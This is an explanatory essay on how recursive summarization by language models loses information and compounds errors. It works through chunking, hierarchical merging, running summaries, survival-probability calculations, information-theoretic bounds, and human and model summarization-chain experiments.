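# How information is lost and errors build up when summaries are summarized again

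## How a long text is summarized in steps

Recursive summarization shortens a text that is too long for a language model to process at once. A program cuts the text into consecutive pieces, the model summarizes each piece, and the model then summarizes those summaries in groups until only one remains. A common variant keeps one summary and revises it after each new piece. Researchers have used these methods on novels and court files. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on summarizing dialogue as it streams in, includes prompts for both methods.

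Any summary loses information, so nobody can reconstruct the original text from it. Summarizing in steps adds a further problem, because later steps usually work from the earlier summaries instead of the original. If one step leaves out a detail, the steps after it can't recover it, and if it adds a mistake, the next step receives that mistake with nothing to distinguish it from the facts around it.

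### Why cut the text at all

The context window is the amount of text a language model can handle at one time, including both the input and the model's answer. Developers measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. OpenAI puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used models from the GPT-3 family, whose window was 2,048 tokens, or some 1,500 words. The books they trained on averaged more than 100,000 words, enough to fill about 65 such windows, so they had to divide each book into sections.

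Context windows have since grown much larger. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's current flagship model, enough to hold most novels whole. There are still reasons to split a text into pieces. A model may use a full window badly, and Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. Longer inputs also take more computation. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) points out that part of the computation inside a standard model grows with the square of the input's length, so twice the text means about four times the work in that part. And some inputs, such as a conversation that goes on for months, have no fixed length, so no window is certain to hold them.

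Wu and colleagues also cut books into parts to save people time. They trained their model on human judgments, and a person needed over 12 hours to read a full book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one small summarizing task took. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI's announcement of the work, presents the cutting mainly as a way for people to check a model's work on a task too big to check directly.

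### Hierarchical merging

A program first cuts the source text into chunks. If the text is *L* tokens long and each chunk holds *C* tokens, there are *L*/*C* chunks, rounded up. Wu and colleagues tried to cut at section and chapter breaks but did not guarantee it. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, ensured only that each chunk ended with a complete sentence. Wu and colleagues found that moving the cuts, with everything else fixed, changed the summaries significantly.

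The model then summarizes each chunk. In the basic procedure, these leaf summaries are the only ones the model writes with the source text in its input. Next, the program joins as many neighbouring leaf summaries as will fit, and the model writes one summary of them all. In Chang and colleagues' version, they fit if the instructions, the summaries to merge and any earlier context together stay below *W* − *G*, where *W* is the context window and *G* is the room set aside for the new summary. Doing this for the whole book produces a shorter row of summaries, and the program repeats the process on that row.

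A summary tree is a drawing of the process, with each summary above the ones it came from. A summary's height is the number of levels it is above the leaf summaries, so leaf summaries have height 0 and the final summary has the greatest height.

```
def tree_summary(text):
    parts = cut(text)                        # chunks of source text
    while True:
        summaries = []
        for part in parts:
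            summaries.append(summarize(part, earlier=summaries))
        if len(summaries) == 1:
            return summaries[0]
        parts = group_neighbours(summaries)  # each group is one new input
```

The variable `parts` holds source text on the first pass through the loop only. After that it holds summaries.

A page from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, a problem the argument `earlier` partly addresses. Wu and colleagues filled whatever space remained in the window with earlier summaries from the same level of the tree. Chang and colleagues do this when merging summaries, but not when summarizing chunks. In a small window, the earlier summaries cover little of the book. A chunk of 600 tokens and a summary of 128 leave about 1,300 of the 2,048 tokens free, which is room for ten earlier leaf summaries at full length, covering 6,000 tokens of a book that may run to 120,000.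 Wu and colleagues also tried variants that included the preceding text itself, unsummarized, but these did worse, which they attributed to the short window.

### Incremental updating

Chang and colleagues worried that hierarchical merging would handle some novels poorly, especially those that jump between time periods or points of view, because the model summarizes later chunks without knowing what came before. In incremental updating, the model reads the chunks in order and updates one running summary.

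```
def running_summary(text):
    chunks = cut(text)
    summary = summarize(chunks[0])
    for chunk in chunks[1:]:
        summary = update(summary, chunk)
        if len(summary) > LIMIT:
            summary = compress(summary)
    return summary
```

The separate `compress` step exists because Chang and colleagues noticed that their models, when updating a summary, kept adding material and hardly ever removed any, despite instructions to the contrary. The summary then outgrows its limit, and the program has to prompt the model to shorten it. An overlong summary is less of a problem in a tree, where the program prompts the model to write it again.

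Each `update` is more complicated than a merge because the model has to decide what to take from the new chunk and what to drop from the old summary, and may also have to rearrange the whole summary. The advantage is that the model always has a summary of the story so far. Both procedures are still used with little change. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for evaluating book summaries, uses Chang and colleagues' procedures with chunks of 2,048 tokens. LangChain, an open-source programming library, offers both, calling hierarchical merging "map-reduce" and incremental updating "refine".

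### One tree in numbers

Wu and colleagues split an average book into about 200 chunks of around 600 tokens each. The model summarized each chunk, then merged these leaf summaries ten to thirteen at a time into about 20 summaries at height 1. Above that, it merged up to eight summaries at a time, and the tree usually ended at height 3. Leaf summaries could not exceed 128 tokens, summaries at height 1 could not exceed 192, and those at greater heights could not exceed 384.

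The most text a level can hold is the number of summaries at that level times the length limit for each. The totals below are calculated from the stated limits, not measured. The figure of three summaries at height 2 is also inferred, by dividing 20 summaries into groups of at most eight. The last column gives the compression ratio, which is the length of a step's input divided by the length of its output.

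| Level | Number of texts | Tokens in each | Most tokens at this level | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | about 200 chunks | about 600 | about 120,000 | |
| Height 0 | about 200 | 128 | 25,600 | 4.7 |
| Height 1 | about 20 | 192 | 3,840 | 6.7 |
| Height 2 | 3 | 384 | about 1,150 | 3.3 |
| Height 3 | 1 | 384 | 384 | 3.0 |

The final summary of the book has fewer than 300 words, and the whole tree compresses the text by a factor of a little over 300. Measured in tokens, most of the loss happens at the bottom of the tree, where the leaf summaries remove about 94,000 of the book's 120,000 tokens.

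Actual summaries were shorter than this. Wu and colleagues raised the upper limit from 192 to 384 partway through the project, but typical lengths stayed much closer to 192, so the last two rows probably overstate the length of the text by about a factor of two. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* reports word counts for one real tree, taken from OpenAI's demonstration page. *Romeo and Juliet* went from 25,433 words to 5,809 in 72 leaf summaries, then to 692 in seven summaries, and finally to 116. The compression ratios were 4.4, 8.4 and 6.0, compared with the 5 to 10 that Wu and colleagues aimed for at each step.

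The two procedures differ sharply in how often the model rewrites a given detail. In the example tree, a detail from any chunk has to survive four rewritings to reach the top, one at each height from 0 to 3. With a running summary over the same 200 chunks, a detail from the first chunk can go through up to about 200 rewritings, plus any calls to `compress`, while a detail from the last chunk goes through one or two. The actual number may be lower because the model may carry a sentence over unchanged from one version to the next. The maximum also depends on the chunk size, and at 2,048 tokens per chunk the same book takes 59 steps.

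Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis*, for the related problem of condensing passages found by a search. Reducing *N* passages to *M* by one merge after another can put an early passage through the model *N* − *M* times. In a tree of paired merges, that number grows only with the logarithm of *N*. They prefer the tree because each merge may lose or invent information.

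### Faithfulness, coverage and coherence

Wu and colleagues had people rate their summaries on three main criteria, and later papers use much the same ones. Faithfulness, which they call accuracy, is how well the source text supports the claims in the summary. Coverage is how well the summary captures what is important in the source text, so both trivial details and important omissions lower it. Coherence is how well the summary makes sense without the source text.

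Only coherence can be judged without opening the book, so it is by far the easiest to measure. Chang and colleagues based their whole evaluation on it and discussed faithfulness only through examples, because books were too long for existing fact-checking methods. But a summary can be fully coherent and still unfaithful to the book. If it invents a tidy cause for every event, it will be more coherent than a summary that leaves a gap where the cause is missing.

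A summary's faithfulness rating depends on what the rater compares it with. Wu and colleagues' raters compared each summary with its direct input, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. A merged summary could therefore be rated fully accurate even if it repeated a false statement from the level below.

### Three failures in one story

An invented story shows how this goes wrong. Ines quarrels with her brother Tomas about selling their dead father's boat. Afterwards she takes the boat's key from its hook and hides it in a tea tin. She walks down to the quay and sits in the boat until one in the morning, and Ruth, the harbour master, notes the time in her log. Two nights later a storm tears the boat from its mooring and wrecks it. Near the end of the book an insurer accuses Tomas of taking the boat out, but he is cleared because he never knew the key was in the tea tin.

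**Cutting a text into chunks can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.** Suppose the first chunk ends with the tea tin. The second then opens with "She walked down to the quay", where "she" is Ines, but the only woman it names is Ruth. A model given only this chunk may well write that Ruth sat in the boat until one. Including earlier summaries in the input would at least give the model Ines's name. Wu and colleagues report a similar real case from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks the heroine for her hand. He wants a dance, which is clear from the chapter but not from the chunk, and the model summarized the request as a marriage proposal.

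**A dropped detail matters later.** "Ines and Tomas quarrel over selling their father's boat" is a good summary of the first chunk, where nothing suggests that a tea tin is worth any of the 128 tokens. But when the tin clears Tomas in a late leaf summary, the merging step has no earlier mention of it to connect this to. This is an omission, a missing detail that the reader needs. Chang and colleagues' annotators flagged many, including one in a summary where "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to a doctrine and the reader never learns who he is. A better model would not necessarily help with the tin, because its importance depends on pages outside the chunk. Wu and colleagues name mystery novels as a hard case for this reason. They consider it even harder to summarize love or resentment that grows slowly and only through hints, because each hint is too slight to include in its own chapter's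 summary.

**A merge produces a hallucinated link.** The model now has to join "Ines and Tomas quarrel over selling the boat" to "The boat is wrecked on the rocks." Both are true, but the result may be "After the quarrel, Tomas wrecks the boat," which is false. A hallucinated link is a connection of identity, cause or time that the summary asserts between events and the source text does not support. Merging prompts tend to encourage such links. *Don't Scroll Back* uses a prompt for "one cohesive summary" that preserves all factual details, and when the input summaries contain no connection, the easiest way to make the result cohesive is to add one. Confused characters and misattributed actions are first on the list of problems that Wu and colleagues' raters reported. The researchers thought that concatenating summaries probably made this worse, though they did not test it. Incremental updating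 also requires such a join at every step, but one side of it is still the book's original text.

These errors also compound, because each step builds on the faulty output of the one before. If the leaf summary had kept the storm, the merge would have been less likely to name Tomas as the cause of the wreck. Further up the tree, the model's input includes the claims that Tomas wrecked the boat and that a tea tin cleared him, but not the pages that would resolve the contradiction. The model may leave out that he was cleared, or it may write that he was guilty and got away with it, and either version would read well.

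## A calculation of how loss and error grow with each step

A simple calculation shows how quickly the failures in the boat story can add up. It also shows which small changes in the assumptions lead to very different answers.

### What a summary can hold at most

Suppose a reader of the story will want to know whether Tomas took the boat out. Call the answer *A*, the source text *X* and the summary *S*. Mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *X*), is the average amount by which reading *X* reduces a reader's uncertainty about *A*. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand. If the model writes *S* from *X* and knows nothing else about *A*, the three form a chain, *A* → *X* → *S*, and the data processing inequality applies:

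*I*(*A*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

The summary cannot hold more information about the answer than the source text does, and the same limit applies each time the summary is rewritten. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply this to a running summary in *ConCise*, a method for condensing search results over several rounds. If no later passage repeats a fact, the information about that fact can only stay the same or fall from one version of the summary to the next.

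Both conditions can fail. A running summary recovers a dropped detail if a later chapter mentions it again. A model trained on *Pride and Prejudice* may also fill a gap with information from its training, which comes from outside the chain.

The inequality doesn't give the size of the loss. Its two sides are equal if the model copies out the whole text, but also if it reduces the novel to "Tomas did not take the boat" and readers only ask about that. A limit on length guarantees some loss once the reader needs more information than the summary can hold. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to keep running summaries, shows that *K* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* can hold at most *K* log₂ *V* + 1 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a leaf summary of 128 tokens holds at most about 2,000 bits. Real sentences hold far less, since most strings of tokens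 aren't sentences.

Shortening a text makes it denser. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, rewrote solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as it could. A typical solution went from about 2,100 characters to 590. A compression program based on a language model shrank the original to 5.3% of its size but the rewrite only to 9.5%, so each character of the rewrite carried nearly twice as much information. The total compressed size still fell, by roughly 40% according to the paper and by about half according to these figures. However, this measure includes every unpredictable word, whether or not a reader needs it.

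Whether a loss matters depends partly on what the reader can infer from the rest. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (Graves, Ning and Basu, 2019) treats a report as a list of yes-or-no items and a summary as a selection from the list. In its example, a weather summary that mentions a typhoon can leave out the high winds, heavy rain and low visibility, because a typhoon implies all of them. It should keep the high UV index, which a typhoon does not imply. Graves and colleagues then weight each loss by importance. The choice of weights largely determines which summary is best, since they note that any fixed rule for summarizing is optimal under some choice of weights.

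A model summarizing a long text usually doesn't know the weight of each detail. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper on memory for AI systems, points out that such a system compresses text before anyone has asked a question about it. The tea tin's weight only becomes clear later, and no reader could infer the tin from the quarrel.

### Survival and error with a constant rate

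In the simplest model, each rewriting keeps a detail with the same probability *r*, whatever happened before. The detail then survives *n* rewritings with probability *rⁿ*. A detail in the example tree goes through four rewritings, so at *r* = 0.8 its chance of reaching the final summary is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

In a running summary of the same 200 chunks, a detail recorded from the first chunk must survive 199 more updates. If each update keeps it with probability 0.99, it has a 13.5% chance of lasting to the end. To match the tree's 41%, each update would have to keep it with probability 0.9955, which is much higher than the tree's probability at each step.

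It is hard for a short summary to retain early content over many updates because, once the summary is full, anything the model adds has to displace something else. If the limit is 384 tokens and each update adds 20, about 5% of the old text has to go each time, and practically nothing from the first chunk lasts 199 updates. A survival rate of 0.9955 per update leaves room for fewer than two new tokens per chunk. The model can make some space by tightening its wording, but it can't keep doing that for 200 chunks.

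Details from later chunks go through fewer updates, so the average share that survives is higher than the share for the first chunk. At *r* = 0.99, about 43% of all details reach the final summary, slightly more than in the tree at *r* = 0.8. In the tree, details from every chunk are equally likely to survive, while the running summary keeps nearly everything from the last chunk and very little from the first.

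The formula for errors is similar. If each rewriting introduces an error into a claim with probability *e*, the chance of at least one error after *n* rewritings is 1 − (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. At *e* = 0.05, that chance is about 19% after four rewritings. A final summary with ten such claims would then have nearly two faulty ones on average. If the claims go wrong independently, the chance of at least one faulty claim would be 87%. Over 199 updates, *e* would have to be about 0.001 to keep the chance of an error in a single claim at 19%.

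A faulty claim reaches the top of the tree only if each later summary includes it. At *r* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.05, about 41 of every 100 details reach the top, 33 of them intact and 8 with an error. This assumes that an error does not affect a claim's chance of being kept. An error may raise that chance, because "Tomas wrecks the boat" is the kind of event that a later summary would include.

In some systems, old errors fade. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) covers a memory made of numbers instead of text. Each step shrinks the old contents, along with the errors in them. If each step multiplies the old contents and errors by 0.9 and adds a new error of at most ε, the total error never exceeds ε + 0.9ε + 0.81ε + …, which is 10ε.

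Something similar happens when a running summary drops a false claim along with other old material. Suppose each update adds 0.05 false claims on average and keeps each old claim with probability 0.99. The number of false claims then levels off at five. If the probability is 0.9, it levels off at 0.5, but true details are lost just as fast. The comparison is imperfect because a false claim in a summary can lead the model to write another one. Yan and colleagues avoid rewriting by only adding to a list of conclusions, which keeps the false ones along with the true.

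### Merging in sequence and in parallel

Guo and colleagues prefer merging in a tree, which could preserve much more detail. Suppose a program has to reduce 64 passages to four, merging two at a time. In sequence, a single passage may go through all 60 merges. If the program merges separate pairs in parallel, the number of passages falls from 64 to 32, 16, 8 and then 4, so no passage goes through more than four merges. At *r* = 0.95, a detail that goes through all 60 merges in sequence has a 4.6% chance of surviving, while any detail merged in parallel has at least an 81% chance.

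The fewest possible rewritings may not always be best, because *r* also depends on how much each step has to cut. Four steps that each halve a text leave one-sixteenth of it. If each halving keeps a detail with probability 0.9, all four keep it with probability of about 0.66. A single cut to one-sixteenth is better only if it keeps the detail with a higher probability than that.

Guo and colleagues found only small differences between the two orders. They measured F1, a score for the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. On three sets of questions that draw on several passages, merging in parallel raised F1 by at least 4% when the program paired the least relevant passages with each other, but by only 0.5% to 1.5% when it attached each weak passage to a stronger one that overlapped with it. On a fourth set, TriviaQA, parallel merging did slightly worse. The gap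 would surely have been much larger if most passages had faced odds of 4.6% in one order and 81% in the other. Probably few passages came near the worst case, or each merge lost little of the information needed to answer the questions. The merging prompts in this test included the question, which should help the model keep that information.

### Some details last longer than others

The constant-rate model assumes that a detail that has survived three summaries is no more likely to survive a fourth than any other detail. This is implausible, because a death or a marriage will probably appear in every summary of a novel, while the time in a harbour master's log will probably appear in few.

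Suppose a book has 1,000 details. Half of them each have a 0.95 probability of being kept in each rewriting, and the other half each have a probability of 0.3, so the average rate is 0.625. The table compares the expected number of details left with the number we would get by applying the average rate to every detail, both rounded to whole numbers.

| Rewritings | Durable details left | Fragile details left | All details left | Predicted from the average rate |
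|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 150 | 625 | 625 |
| 2 | 451 | 45 | 496 | 391 |
| 3 | 429 | 14 | 442 | 244 |
| 4 | 407 | 4 | 411 | 153 |

After four rewritings, 41% of the details are left, although the average retention rate predicts 15%. The first summary removes most of the fragile details, so the second starts with mostly durable ones and loses a smaller share. The fourth rewriting keeps 93% of the details left by the third. More details survive than the average rate predicts whenever some details have higher retention rates than others, because the average of the rates' fourth powers is then higher than the fourth power of the average rate. Extrapolating from the loss in the first summary therefore overestimates the later losses.

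The mixed book ends with 41% of its details, the same as a book where every detail has a rate of 0.8, so counting the surviving details doesn't distinguish the two. But with a constant rate, the surviving details are a random sample of the book's details, while in the mixed book, all but four of the 411 are durable and almost every fragile detail is gone. If the plot depends on a tea tin, you can't tell from the overall survival rate whether the final summary will make sense.

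There is some evidence about which details are easily lost. Yan and colleagues found that numbers, timestamps and lists degrade more easily than other content. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* lists negations, units and rejected options among the details that are often needed to answer questions but don't stand out in a text.

Whether a detail survives may depend on its form as well as its content. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tests whether notes about how certain a claim is survive when a model compresses its memory. Notes on their own labelled line survived in three of four cases, and notes in parentheses survived in none of four. Eight cases are far too few to estimate a rate. If the effect is real, a detail's chance of surviving can change each time the model rewrites it, and the fixed halves in the table are too simple. Survival is also easy to mismeasure. The paper's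 automatic scorer counted a note as lost when the model had only reworded "(unconfirmed)" as "pending confirmation".

### Two clues that matter only together

All these formulas treat details one at a time. In a variation of the story, Ines hides the key in either the tea tin or the coffee tin. Tomas drinks only tea or only coffee and never opens the other tin, so he can find the key only if his drink matches the tin. All four combinations of tin and drink are equally likely.

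A reader who knows only which tin has the key, or only what Tomas drinks, still has even odds of being right about whether he could have found the key. A reader who knows both is certain. Each clue alone gives 0 bits of information about the answer, and the two together give 1 bit.

When the tin is in chapter 1 and the drink is in chapter 20, a model that sees only chapter 1 has no reason to keep the tin. This is true even if the prompt includes the question and the model judges perfectly what chapter 1 reveals about the answer. A model that sees only chapter 20 likewise has no reason to keep the drink. If both details are dropped, the merging step can't recover the answer, even though no step discarded anything that was informative on its own.

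A running summary has the same problem in chapter 1, where the tin still looks worthless. But if the model happens to keep the tin, only that clue has to last until chapter 20, when the model can replace both clues with the answer. In a tree, each clue has to survive separately until they reach the same merge. Clues from the same group of ten chunks meet after each has been rewritten once, and clues from opposite ends of the book meet after each has been rewritten three times. If *r* = 0.8 and the clues survive independently, both reach the merge 64% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second.

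Guo and colleagues designed their method partly for such clues. A standard search system keeps the passages that score highest for relevance and discards the rest, while their program merges the weak passages. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several passages, pairing weak passages with each other gave an F1 of 35.5, compared with 23.8 for the best of the other systems they tested. Attaching weak passages to strong ones did just as well, at 35.9. This suggests that keeping the weak passages in some form helps, but not that they must be merged with each other first.

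### A limit on the total loss

Jeong and colleagues prove a bound on how much a running summary can lose. Let *Y* be what the reader wants to know. The loss after step *t* is the information about *Y* that someone with the summary would still gain by reading the whole text so far. It has two parts:

total loss = what the model drops from its input at step *t* + what the earlier text could still add to that input

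The input here is the old summary and the new chunk. Under the paper's assumptions, the second part can't exceed the total loss after the previous step. So if no step loses more than ε, the total loss after *t* steps is at most *t*ε. If each step loses at most 0.01 bits, for example, 200 steps lose at most 2 bits. The actual loss may be smaller. In the constant-rate model, four steps that each lose 20% lose 59% in total rather than 80%.

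The proof makes the strong assumption that each new chunk depends on the past only through *Y*. Once a reader knows the answer, the earlier chapters must not help predict what comes next. The two clues violate this assumption. If a reader knows that Tomas could have found the key, the tin in chapter 1 still reveals what he drinks in chapter 20. Neither step drops any information about *Y* from its own input, so the bound on the loss is zero, but the true loss is 1 bit. The two-part equation still holds, and the whole bit is in the second part.

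Ordinary texts violate the assumption too. Jeong and colleagues apply their framework to scientific papers, with *Y* as the answers to some questions about each paper. The next page of a paper surely depends on more of the earlier pages than those answers. One fix is to let *Y* include everything that later chunks depend on, such as where the key is. Omitting the tin then counts as a loss in chapter 1, and the bound holds. But this larger *Y* may not fit into the summary, which would make some loss unavoidable.

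The paper also shows that a running summary can avoid loss entirely if the new state of knowledge about *Y* can be worked out from the previous state and the new chunk alone, and the summary has room for any such state. Counting how often the boat appears in Ruth's log meets this condition, because the new count depends only on the old count and the new chunk. The question about the tins doesn't meet it, because the odds after chapter 1 are even whichever tin Ines chose. Someone who records only the odds therefore loses which tin she chose, and chapter 20 requires that information. Even where the condition holds, the result shows only that a lossless way of summarizing exists, and a model may not find it.

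Doing the best possible job at each step isn't enough either. Jeong and colleagues describe a model that fills its whole summary with true but irrelevant details from the first chunk, because it has nothing else to put there yet. Later it has to leave out new facts or overwrite old ones, and it may overwrite the wrong ones.

The theorem connects lost information to its practical effect by bounding how much reward a system can lose by acting on the summary. The bound shrinks slowly, with the square root of the information lost. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each step into the future counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, losing about 0.014 bits of information allows a shortfall in reward of up to 14, when the largest possible shortfall is 20. The theorem guarantees that a small enough loss of information does little harm, but at 0.014 bits it rules out very little.

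### When merging removes errors

Merging can also make a summary more reliable than its inputs. In their paper on *RGMem*, a memory system for chat assistants, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider a trait that a user is equally likely to have or lack. The system makes an odd number of independent observations, each wrong with the same probability below one half, and the summary records the majority result. They prove that with enough observations, the majority result holds more information about the trait than any single observation.

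If each observation is wrong 20% of the time, for instance, the majority of five observations is wrong 5.8% of the time. One observation holds 0.28 bits about the trait, the majority holds 0.68, and all five together hold 0.76. The majority is more informative than any single observation but less informative than the full set, so the data processing inequality still holds.

Summaries fit this model when many chunks separately give evidence about the same thing, the summarizer's mistakes are independent, and the merging step follows the majority. A user's tastes, expressed over months of conversation, may come close to meeting these conditions. A fact that a novel states once does not, because only one chunk gives evidence about it. Independence is also doubtful, since the same summarizer reads every chunk. If it misunderstands an idiom the same way each time, five readings give no more evidence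 than one. And when the input for a chunk includes earlier summaries, the summarizer may repeat an old mistake, which then looks like a second observation.

Tian and colleagues illustrate the benefit with six facts that a model extracts from one conversation. Five are true and concern a trip to London, and the sixth, a romantic weekend in Paris, is a hallucination. The system summarizes a topic only once it has three facts about it, so it summarizes the facts about the flight, hotel and museum together and leaves the Paris weekend as a single raw fact. At the next level, the model looks for common themes and drops the Paris fact.

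The same threshold holds back two true facts, a theatre ticket and a wish to try afternoon tea, because each also stands alone. The top-level profile describes someone with an organized and culturally focused approach to travel, and no longer mentions London. RGMem keeps the raw facts in a separate store, so a later search can still find them. A basic summary tree has no such store, and a merging step that counted mentions would treat the tea tin the same as the weekend in Paris.

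## Chains in which each summary is made from the last

A chain is the simplest setup for measuring how much information survives repeated summarizing. One person or model summarizes a text, the next summarizes that summary, and so on, without splitting the text into chunks or merging summaries. The last summary may be poor because of the repeated rewriting or just because it is short. To tell which, an experimenter can compare it with summaries of the same length that other people write directly from the original.

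### Sixteen medical abstracts

In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West ran this experiment with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They used 16 abstracts of about 2,000 characters from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, four each on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. The first worker in a chain shortened the abstract to about 1,000 characters, the next shortened that summary to 500, and later workers cut it to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters (about ten words). Each abstract went through eight chains. For comparison, workers also summarized each abstract directly, eight times at each length, so there were 128 chain summaries and 128 direct ones per length.

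No worker wrote two summaries of one abstract at the same length, so a single careless person couldn't spoil several chains. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting. They had considered keeping the length constant, which would have removed the effect of shortening, but then workers could have reproduced what they read.

The researchers tracked key phrases from the abstract, such as "coffee" or "229,119", and facts, which were short sentences about the participants, the intervention, the outcomes or the conclusion. An abstract had around nine facts, one of them the conclusion. Three crowd workers graded each fact in each summary. A fact got an A if the summary captured it apart from insignificant details, a B if the summary kept its essence but lost a lot of detail, a C if it was missing or barely there, and a D if the summary contradicted the original. The workers disagreed in a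 third of cases, and the researchers reviewed all the grades by hand.

The key phrases in a summary don't always show whether its facts are right. One worker mistyped 173,141 as 173,131 and wrote "risk of death" for "mortality", which lost two key phrases but hardly any meaning. It is worse when a summary keeps the key phrases but gets the facts wrong. In the abstract on coffee, drinking it is associated with a higher risk of death until the study accounts for smoking and other factors, and then the association reverses. As one chain's summaries got shorter, this reversal became harder to follow, and the last summary contradicted the study's conclusion.

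### Loss from shortness and loss from the chain

If a fact appears in a share *d* of direct summaries and a share *c* of chain summaries of the same length, then shortness accounts for a loss of 1 − *d* and the chain for a further loss of *d* − *c*. Both groups did the same task at 1,000 characters, so the comparison only becomes informative at 500.

Chain summaries did lose more than direct ones. At every length, they kept fewer key phrases, although the gap narrowed towards the end. They also captured fewer facts fully and contained more contradictions, a difference that tended to grow with each step. The conclusion was affected most. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that chain summaries represented it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. For conclusions with an A, they report a gap of more than 15 points.

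The next table shows which facts made up the A grades. In each cell, the first number is for chain summaries and the second for direct ones. The numbers are shares of all facts graded A at that length, so they don't give the chance that a fact survives.

| Characters | Participants | Intervention | Outcomes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38% / 35% | 34% / 33% | 17% / 18% | 10% / 14% |
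| 250 | 36% / 32% | 36% / 34% | 16% / 18% | 12% / 16% |
| 125 | 32% / 25% | 41% / 37% | 18% / 20% | 8% / 18% |
| 64 | 29% / 14% | 50% / 52% | 17% / 21% | 4% / 13% |

The conclusion was one of nine facts, so picking facts at random would give it a share of about 11%. Its share was slightly higher than that in direct summaries of 64 characters, but less than half as large in chain summaries. Facts about who took part had twice the share in chain summaries that they had in direct ones. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because "Coffee consumption linked to lower death risk in nonsmokers" states the conclusion in 59 characters.

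I would have expected a chain to lose peripheral details first. The researchers apparently expected this too, and they call the result a "tunnel vision" effect.

One likely reason is that a conclusion includes an intervention, an outcome, a direction and often a condition such as "in nonsmokers", and a mistake in any of them makes the conclusion wrong. Even when a chain summary still contained the conclusion, the next worker was less likely to preserve it than a worker who had the abstract.

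The chains also test the earlier calculation with durable and fragile details, in which the share surviving each step rises as the fragile ones disappear. As the calculation predicts, a key phrase that had survived several steps was more likely to survive the next one. But facts became less likely to survive with each step, even though the weakest had already gone. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some phrases are durable in themselves, while a fact's survival depends on how a particular summary words it. Counting the surviving names and numbers in a chain will therefore make the later steps look better than they are.

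Keeping the original wording may protect the facts. The researchers paired chain summaries that captured a similar amount of factual content but kept different numbers of key phrases. In the later steps, the summaries with more of the original phrases lost less of that content when the next worker shortened them, but in the first steps there was little difference. The researchers acknowledge that retained key phrases are only a rough sign that a worker stuck to the original wording.

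### Good and careless summaries early in a chain

An average over eight chains doesn't show how much each result depends on the summary the worker received. So for each abstract and length, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues picked the chain summary whose source had the most A grades among the eight summaries at the previous length. They compared these "best-ancestor" summaries with the direct ones, then did the same for summaries made from the worst source.

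Workers who had the best source captured most kinds of fact at least as well as workers who had the abstract. The exceptions were the general description of the intervention and the conclusion, where even workers with the best source did worse than those who had read the abstract. These results don't violate the data processing inequality, which limits how much information a summary can hold but not how well a reader can use it. A layperson may do better with 500 characters of plain language than with 2,000 characters full of medical terms.

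With the worst source, the results were well below those of direct summarizing. Workers further down the chain did not have the abstract, so they could not repair the damage. Workers' knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered less in the chains for the same reason. Among those who summarized abstracts directly, workers with high scores on a medical quiz lost significantly fewer facts than workers with low scores, but in the chains, quiz scores made no significant difference to how many facts survived.

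Using the best-ancestor effect requires knowing which of the eight summaries is best, and the researchers knew only because they had graded all of them against the abstract. The benefit may also be smaller for a language model, which probably handles a page of medical prose better than a layperson does.

### Language models that shorten a text repeatedly

The closest experiment with a recent language model is in *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026). The researchers wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, percentages and hedges. They gave the article to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message and the same instruction. Each chain continued for 100 steps, and the researchers ran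 100 chains.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) were left at the end. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 steps. If the model had kept losing two-thirds of the remaining details every 20 steps, only about 0.1 details would have been left after 100. The place name survived in every run, but the vote count survived in only 30%. Percentages and quotations had half-lives of one to three steps, and hedges had a half-life of one step, so the councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could lose the word "likely" almost at once.

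This levelling off fits a mixture of durable and fragile details, but the text also stopped shrinking. It settled at around 50 words, and because the instruction set no length limit, the model could then pass on a short message almost whole. The workers in the 2019 study had to halve the text every time. Ghafouri and Ferrara compared the final messages with the article, not with 50-word summaries written directly from it, so their result doesn't separate the effect of repeated summarizing from the effect of shortening. The article lost 74% of its words and 66% of its marked details, so shortening could account for most of the lost details.

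Another of the study's source texts presented three views on data privacy. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three remained on average, and most of that loss came early. But words such as "framework" and "pillars", which turn a disagreement between people into an analytical scheme, kept becoming more common throughout the chain.

In *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) instead kept the length nearly constant. In their five-step chains, people or models summarized a paragraph in 50 to 60 words and then summarized each summary at the same length, so almost all the shortening happened in the first step. The researchers report that chains of models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral Saba, preserved meaning better than chains of people. That is plausible, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues rejected this design because it allows copying, and a model that repeats its input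 almost word for word will preserve meaning well.

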